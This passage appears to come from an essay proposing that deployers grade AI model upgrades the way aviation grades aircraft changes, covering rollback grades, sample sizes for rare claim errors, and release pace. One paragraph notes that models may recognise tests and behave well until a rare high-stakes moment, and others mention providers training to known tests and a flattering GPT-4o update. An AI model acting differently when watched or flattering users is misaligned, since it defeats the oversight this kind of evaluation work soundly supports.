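Going back to the old version is also a change, and the insurer should grade it before the release. With the original prompts, a rollback would bring back the 160 errors that the new version had corrected. Handlers who had stopped retyping handwritten amounts would have to start again, which is harder than stopping, so this row becomes level C for training. Missing documents become only level A, because it does no harm if handlers keep checking for them. The old prompts must be restored with the old model, which calls for a level B check. The rollback is therefore C/B overall. Handlers would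 have no time to practise in an emergency, so the software should be ready to block any payment with a handwritten amount until a handler has retyped it.

### How many cases are enough?

The insurer also worries about a rarer failure, where the assistant recommends paying a claim that the policy excludes. The insurer wants to be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The insurer needs enough cases for this chance to be at most 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000:

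0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The insurer therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free cases gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible failure rate. With no failures, the 2,000 logged claims could rule out only rates above 0.15%, and the 300 with missing documents only rates above 1%. If one failure occurs, the insurer needs about 4,700 cases in total.

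This test is also hard for good systems to pass. An assistant that fails once in 2,000 claims, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 cases.

Supervised use would supply 3,000 claims in six working days, but somebody would have to check every one and recognise the failure when it happened. The result also assumes that future claims resemble the tested ones, which might not be true in the week after a flood. Even 1 in 1,000 is a modest standard, since it allows one such recommendation every two days. Handlers would still have to approve payments.

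### Can anyone test a model as thoroughly as an aircraft?

Aviation has a list of manoeuvres and official standards for flying them, but there is no agreed measure of how a language model "handles". The most promising substitute is Bansal and colleagues' local compatibility, because it accounts for which answers users trust. The insurer could estimate it by counting negative flips only among the kinds of recommendation that handlers usually approve without checking.

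That works for claims, which have right and wrong outcomes, but not for open-ended conversation, where Usama and Qadir could not certify any update. A colder tone can also matter a great deal to someone without making any answer wrong.

A model also accepts any text, so no set of tests can cover everything it might receive. Grading deployments instead of models mostly solves this problem when the deployment has a narrow use. The claims assistant receives only claim files, and the insurer has years of them to test with, though they won't include new kinds of fraud. Grading deployments doesn't solve the problem for a product such as ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything.

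Unlike aircraft, some models can recognise a test and may act differently during it. Supervised use helps here because it is ordinary work, and so do old claim files, which look much like ordinary work to the model when presented with the usual prompts and tools. These checks should reveal common faults, but they would not reliably expose a model that behaved well for months and then misbehaved on a rare occasion when a lot was at stake. Where that is a serious concern, testing is not enough, and the deployer has to limit what the model can do.

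### Training and grading without licences or a board

Airlines can't let pilots fly an aircraft until they have completed the required training for it. An employer can likewise lock the new version until each person has finished the exercises. A consumer service can show a notice or a short interactive lesson, which covers levels A and B, but it can't realistically make millions of customers practise. The scheme would therefore have done little for the people who depended on GPT-4o.

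The lack of an independent board is a more serious problem. A large company can ask its risk or audit team to approve the grades, and a regulator may do this for products such as medical devices. In other cases, deployers would approve their own grades.

Outsiders can't easily check the provider's table either. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Until something like that exists, customers can check the rows that affect them but largely have to trust the provider on the rest.

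Both providers and deployers would have reasons to prefer low grades, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. A provider wants customers to upgrade quickly, and a product manager may not want to pay for two weeks of supervision. Several rules would help:

- The deployer sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results.
- An upgrade that fails T1 can't stay at level A or B unless someone changes the model, prompts or software and repeats the test.
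- Someone records every difference that the deployer left ungraded, with the reason.

These rules should restrain ordinary optimism, but they are weaker against a provider that trains its models to do well on known tests. Abraham and Bucknall warn that behaviour could then drift in areas the tests don't cover, and suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some private. An insurer's own files make a good private test, as long as the provider hasn't trained on them.

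### Upgrades that arrive too fast

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, noted that month that it was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A deployer could not run a two-week supervised trial of each model, but it can skip three releases and compare the fourth with the version it already uses. The automated part of T1 might take only a few hours, and many upgrades may need little more testing than that.

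Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, provide some support for starting with a test that needs few requests. They studied small programs that decide which parts of a screenshot a model should enlarge before it clicks. After moving from one Claude model to a larger one, they had to decide whether each program was still worth using. A full retest took two to four requests per task. A reduced test, in which the new model looked at the images the old model had selected, took one.

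The lightweight test led to decisions at least as good as those from partial retests. In three of four settings, keeping the old decisions gave the best possible result. But no program changed from clearly helpful to clearly harmful or the reverse, so the study can't show whether a lightweight test would detect the kind of change that requires re-certification.

Deployers can't skip a release when the provider forces them to upgrade. Google has given two weeks' notice or less before redirecting requests for some models, which is too short for a level D trial. The deployer would have to suspend the feature, have people review everything, or use another model. Providers could prevent this by giving longer notice when their tables show larger differences. Although they don't know every customer's grade, they know whether they have changed how a model deals with missing information.

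When a dangerous fault needs fixing the same day, the deployer can switch first and grade afterwards, provided that it sends a notice at once, has people review the affected work in the meantime, and finishes the checks by a fixed date. OpenAI's reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update would have qualified. The exception is reasonable for a small fix, but extending it to a whole new model that includes one would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Providers should therefore release urgent fixes separately where they can.

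### Where the scheme is worth its cost

Most of the benefit probably comes from the two parts that take the least work, the provider's table and a test of the old prompts. A deployer that already has a test suite could run this test in a day. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, the test and a short notice would be enough.

The full scheme makes sense where staff use a model for a definite job and their employer can train them, mistakes are serious and easy to miss, and the old version stays available long enough for a comparison. Insurance claims meet these conditions, and so do some medical devices. Verint's question-answering service meets most of them, although its wrong answers are usually less serious. For a general chat service, levels C to E are mostly impractical, and a longer overlap between the old and new versions would probably help more.

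Many small deployers don't have 2,000 cases with known answers, but they could pool their cases with others in the same trade. An insurers' association, for example, could keep a private set of claims, test each new version on it and publish suggested grades. Its members would still have to test their own prompts, but they would have a second opinion from someone not selling the model.
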